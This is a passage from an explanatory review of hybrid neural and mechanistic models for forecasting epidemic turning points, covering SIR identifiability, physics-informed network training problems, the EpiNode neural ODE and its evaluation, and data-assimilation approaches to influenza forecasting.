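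*Towards a Unified Theory of Hybrid Neural Models* (Gaskin, Bankowski and Winkelmann, 2026) connects hybrid models with the theory of structural identifiability, which concerns whether perfect data would determine a model's unknown quantities. Perfect data would not determine them for an SIR model with a free β and an unknown number of susceptible people.

An exact fit doesn't show which law is right either. In *Robust Inverse Reconstruction of Time-Varying Transmission Rates*, Wang and Wang (2026) calculated the transmission rate β from five seasons of US data on influenza-like illness, using eight compartmental models that can all reproduce the same data. The models agreed closely on when β rose and fell, which makes the method useful for studying past transmission. But they disagreed on the level of β, which was higher in models with an exposed group or vaccination.

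Past values of β can help forecasting if they follow a regular cycle. For measles in the UK between 1948 and 1956, Pollicott and colleagues found two cycles in β, one of one year and one of four months, and the shorter one matches the three school terms. A forecaster could extend such a cycle into the next year, but couldn't use it to predict a first lockdown.

### A law that omits the cause of the turn

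Holding β constant restores the constraint, but prevalence in the SIR model can then peak only when S falls to γ/β. If people in the worked example halve their contacts when 1% of the population is infectious, prevalence starts to fall immediately. A forecast made that day with the old β would show prevalence rising for another three weeks, to 15%. The forecasts of London's first wave failed this way.

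If the transmission rate β is held constant, the model predicts a definite date for the turning point, but that date may be wrong. If β can vary freely, the model can fit any turning point after it happens but can't predict one. To be useful, a model needs a roughly correct restriction on how β changes, such as a seasonal pattern or a link to the weather.

### Problems in training

Training can fail even with the right equations and enough data. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues showed this with fairly simple physics equations in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021). Their networks could represent the solutions, but the physics penalty made the loss very hard to minimise. Errors fell sharply when the researchers started with an easier version of the equation and gradually made it harder, or trained on one stretch of time after another.

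Fesser, D'Amico-Wong and Qiu found in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) that predictions beyond the training period failed when the range of frequencies in the solution shifted over time, but otherwise stayed close to the truth.

Epidemic curves add a problem of scale. Suppose prevalence is 0.1% early in an outbreak and 10% near the peak. A 50% relative error in the early estimate then adds only a hundredth as much squared error as a 5% relative error near the peak. Training therefore concentrates on the weeks with many cases and may fit the early growth poorly.

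Ziarelli and colleagues deal with this by training in two stages. The first minimises percentage errors, which fits the start and end of each wave but often gets the height of the peak wrong. The second uses a different error measure to correct the peaks.

The equations also allow a trivial solution with no infections, which the data rule out for the past but not for the forecast. If the network's curve fell to zero between two daily collocation points and stayed there, the residual would be zero at every later point, even though the fall itself violates the equations. Such a sudden drop is unlikely because neural networks tend to produce smooth curves, and developers can make it even less likely by choosing new random collocation points throughout training.

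### Building the equations into the model

A neural ODE is a model in which a network gives the rate of change of a state, and a numerical solver adds up these changes over time. In a mechanistic neural ODE, the epidemic equations give the rate of change, and the network supplies only their parameters, such as β and γ. The forecast therefore follows the equations, apart from small numerical errors, without a physics penalty. The developer doesn't have to choose a weight α, and a bad solution can't satisfy the equations at collocation points while violating them elsewhere.

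The equations themselves make a large difference in simulations. Su and colleagues first trained neural ODEs without them on the first 20% of a simulated SIR outbreak. The models had data on all three groups and a rule that the groups must add up to the whole population. They fitted the training period almost perfectly but forecast poorly. Training them to run backwards as well as forwards in time did not fix this.

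A mechanistic neural ODE, which has the SIRS equations built in, reproduced a simulated SIRS outbreak from infection data alone, the task on which the physics-based loss had failed. But the equations do not specify how their rates will change next winter, and the same type of model failed on several seasons of real US data on influenza-like illness. Su and colleagues attribute this failure to influences such as season and waning immunity, whose effects cannot be separated using infection counts alone.

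Developers can also build in laws other than compartmental models. Sun, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Epi2-Net*, object that SIR-based networks treat each region as closed, so they miss infections that travellers bring in. Their model calculates the change in each region's cases from three terms:

- spread between nearby regions
- movement of people, based on mobility data
- changes within the region, which a neural network estimates.

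They report better forecasts than competing models on four COVID-19 datasets. But the term for changes within a region has no susceptible group, so the equations do not include the depletion of susceptible people as a cause of a turning point. The network has to learn from data when local growth will stop.

### How EpiNode makes a forecast

Su and colleagues designed EpiNode to give a mechanistic neural ODE some information about how its rates will change. It uses only the infection series and makes a forecast in five steps:

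1. A method called variational mode decomposition splits the observed curve into a slow trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and a residual of short-term fluctuations. Here "residual" means what is left of the data, not a violation of the equations.
2. The program extends each part past the last observation. It continues the trend along a straight line, repeats the last seasonal cycle, and sets the residual to its past average.
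3. Each part, together with some of its earlier values, goes into its own neural ODE.
4. Another network combines the three results into values of β, γ and δ for each time. It can choose only values within ranges that the researchers set for the disease.
5. A solver uses these rates to move the SIRS equations forward, starting with everyone susceptible except those already infectious.

Training compares the infectious group with the observed data and adjusts all the networks together.

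The forecast only approximately follows the SIRS equations because, after each step, the program mixes 90% of the new state with 10% of the old one to keep the calculation stable. This slows every change by about 10%, as if all three rates were a tenth lower than the network's values.

For a seasonal disease, much of the information about the next peak comes from the second step. If the last wave peaked in late December, the seasonal signal will peak again around the same time of year, and the networks can learn to raise and lower β to match. A first wave has no earlier cycle to repeat, so a predicted peak has to come from the depletion of susceptible people or from what the networks infer from the trend.

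### How well EpiNode works

The final version of the paper reports that EpiNode's errors were 21–63% lower than the best competing model's on each of five datasets, four simulated and one real. The competing models used default settings, while Su and colleagues tuned EpiNode's decomposition and its use of past values for each dataset, so some of the improvement may come from tuning.

In three of the four simulated outbreaks, EpiNode's average peak date was within two time steps of the true date. In the fourth, the SEIRS outbreak, it was seven steps early. The EINN with SIRS equations was about as accurate as EpiNode in two of the four outbreaks, so a physics-based loss was not always worse.

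The real data were for influenza-like illness in the United States. The forecasts began near the start of a new wave, once the model had data from at least one earlier season.

| Model | Average error in peak date | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| EpiNode | 0 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| LSTM | 3 weeks late | 12.3 weeks |
| EINN with SEIRM equations | 3 weeks late | 12.9 weeks |
| EINN with SIRS equations | 14 weeks early | 8.9 weeks |
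| Four other models based on neural ODEs | 28 weeks late | 0–16.7 weeks |
| ARIMA | 28 weeks late | not applicable |

Early and late errors cancel out in these averages, so the LSTM's average of three weeks is much smaller than the errors in some individual runs. The models that were 28 weeks late may not have forecast a winter wave, in which case their highest value could have fallen near the end of the forecast.

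EpiNode's result is impressive next to these models, but they are weak competitors for a seasonal disease. Su and colleagues do not include the natural comparison, a forecast that simply repeats last season. EpiNode's seasonal signal already repeats last season, so the test cannot show whether the SIRS equations improved the forecast of the peak date. The ablations don't show this either, because they change the decomposition and the neural ODEs but never remove the equations.

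An earlier version of the paper also gave an algorithm that decomposed the whole series, including the weeks to be forecast. This would have let the true outcome influence the forecast. In the final version, the decomposition uses only the weeks before the forecast.

EpiNode forecast well in regions with regular seasons, such as region 4 in the Southeast. In region 7 (Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska) and region 10 (Alaska, Idaho, Oregon and Washington), it underpredicted the surge. Su and colleagues attribute this to irregular waves and abrupt changes in peak height, with few similar examples in the training data. The design makes such errors likely, because neither a straight trend nor a repeat of last season can predict an unusually large wave.

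Su and colleagues also report that the estimated rates for influenza were biologically plausible. The fourth step guarantees this by restricting them to a permitted range, so their plausibility is not evidence that the estimates are correct.

### Better data or more detailed biology

A model can use weather data, which do not depend on the infection curve, to change β. In the model by Ziarelli and colleagues, a neural ODE uses the current β, the temperature, the humidity and one number specific to each wave to calculate how β changes. That number stands for influences such as the virus strain, existing immunity and behaviour. A standard SEIR model then uses β to calculate weekly cases.

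For a new wave, the researchers estimate the starting β and a number specific to that wave from its early weeks, then run the equations forward. They report low errors on Italian influenza waves held out of training, using data from 2010 to 2020. In real use, the model would also need weather forecasts, which are useful for only a week or two, so longer epidemic forecasts would have to rely on something like seasonal averages.

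Data assimilation uses new observations to correct a model, and can also adjust quantities that nobody measures. *Forecasting influenza in Europe using a metapopulation model* describes a version that starts with 300 runs of a mechanistic model, each with different settings. For example, the share of people who are susceptible ranges from 40% to 90%. Each week, the program pauses the runs and compares them with reported cases from 12 countries. It then adjusts the number of susceptible and infectious people in each run, along with parameters such as R0.

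Suppose two runs differ only in S. The run with 80% susceptible predicts 500 new cases, and the run with 60% predicts 375. If the true count is 400 and the data are exact, the program moves both runs to 64% susceptible. With noisy data, it moves them only part of the way.

*Forecasting influenza outbreak dynamics in Melbourne from Internet search query surveillance data* describes earlier work that combined data assimilation with the SIRS model and predicted the timing of influenza peaks in 108 US cities four to six weeks ahead. In 2012–13, however, the forecasts often indicated that the peak had passed when cases were still rising. The researchers suspected that intense media attention was partly responsible. In some cities, the model's estimate of total infections exceeded the city's population, which suggests that it converted reported illness into infections incorrectly.

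Mechanistic models also tend not to learn from earlier seasons, as *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting* points out. *Data Assimilation Substitutes for Biological Complexity in Hybrid Influenza Forecasting Models* (2026) compared how much past seasons, extra data and more biological detail would improve such a model. It used eight influenza seasons in North Carolina and forecast hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead.

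| Addition to the model | Improvement in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training on past seasons | 22.4% | 16.4–28.1% |
| Emergency department visits | a further 5.3% | 3.0–7.6% |
| Several influenza subtypes and immunity from earlier seasons | little or none | not given |

Emergency department data also partly made up for biology the model left out. The model did well in retrospective tests, and a simplified version ranked among the top performers at real-time forecasting in the CDC's 2025–26 FluSight challenge.

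These results come from one state and describe average accuracy, not accuracy around peaks. The biological additions also left out changes in contact behaviour. The study is good evidence that data from past seasons help forecast influenza, but it does not show that omitting a cause from the model is unimportant when an outbreak turns for a reason not seen in those seasons.

Training on simulated outbreaks is another way to build the equations into a forecaster. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lessler, 2026) describes Influpaint, which treats a flu season as an image, with weeks along one axis and places along the other. It uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to fill in the missing weeks. Because it generates whole seasons, each forecast includes a peak date. The best training mix was 70% simulated and 30% real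 data. In the 2024–25 FluSight challenge, its forecasts were highly accurate but somewhat overconfident.

Few hybrid forecasters represent behaviour explicitly. Donglin Han's conference talk, *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Using Google Trends and Health-Seeking Behavior*, describes one that does. The model uses machine learning to predict how people seek medical care, then feeds this prediction into an SIR model. Han reports better accuracy, especially around peak seasons, but gives no figures in the abstract. Care-seeking mainly affects how many infections appear in the data, so the model could help distinguish a real turn from a change in reporting. It would not predict a turn caused by people reducing their contacts.

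For that, the equations need to describe how contacts respond to the outbreak, as in the model that Barboza and colleagues fitted to New York City's cases. A neural network could estimate the strength and delay of this response, but case counts alone may not determine them, as in that model. Direct data on contacts could help.
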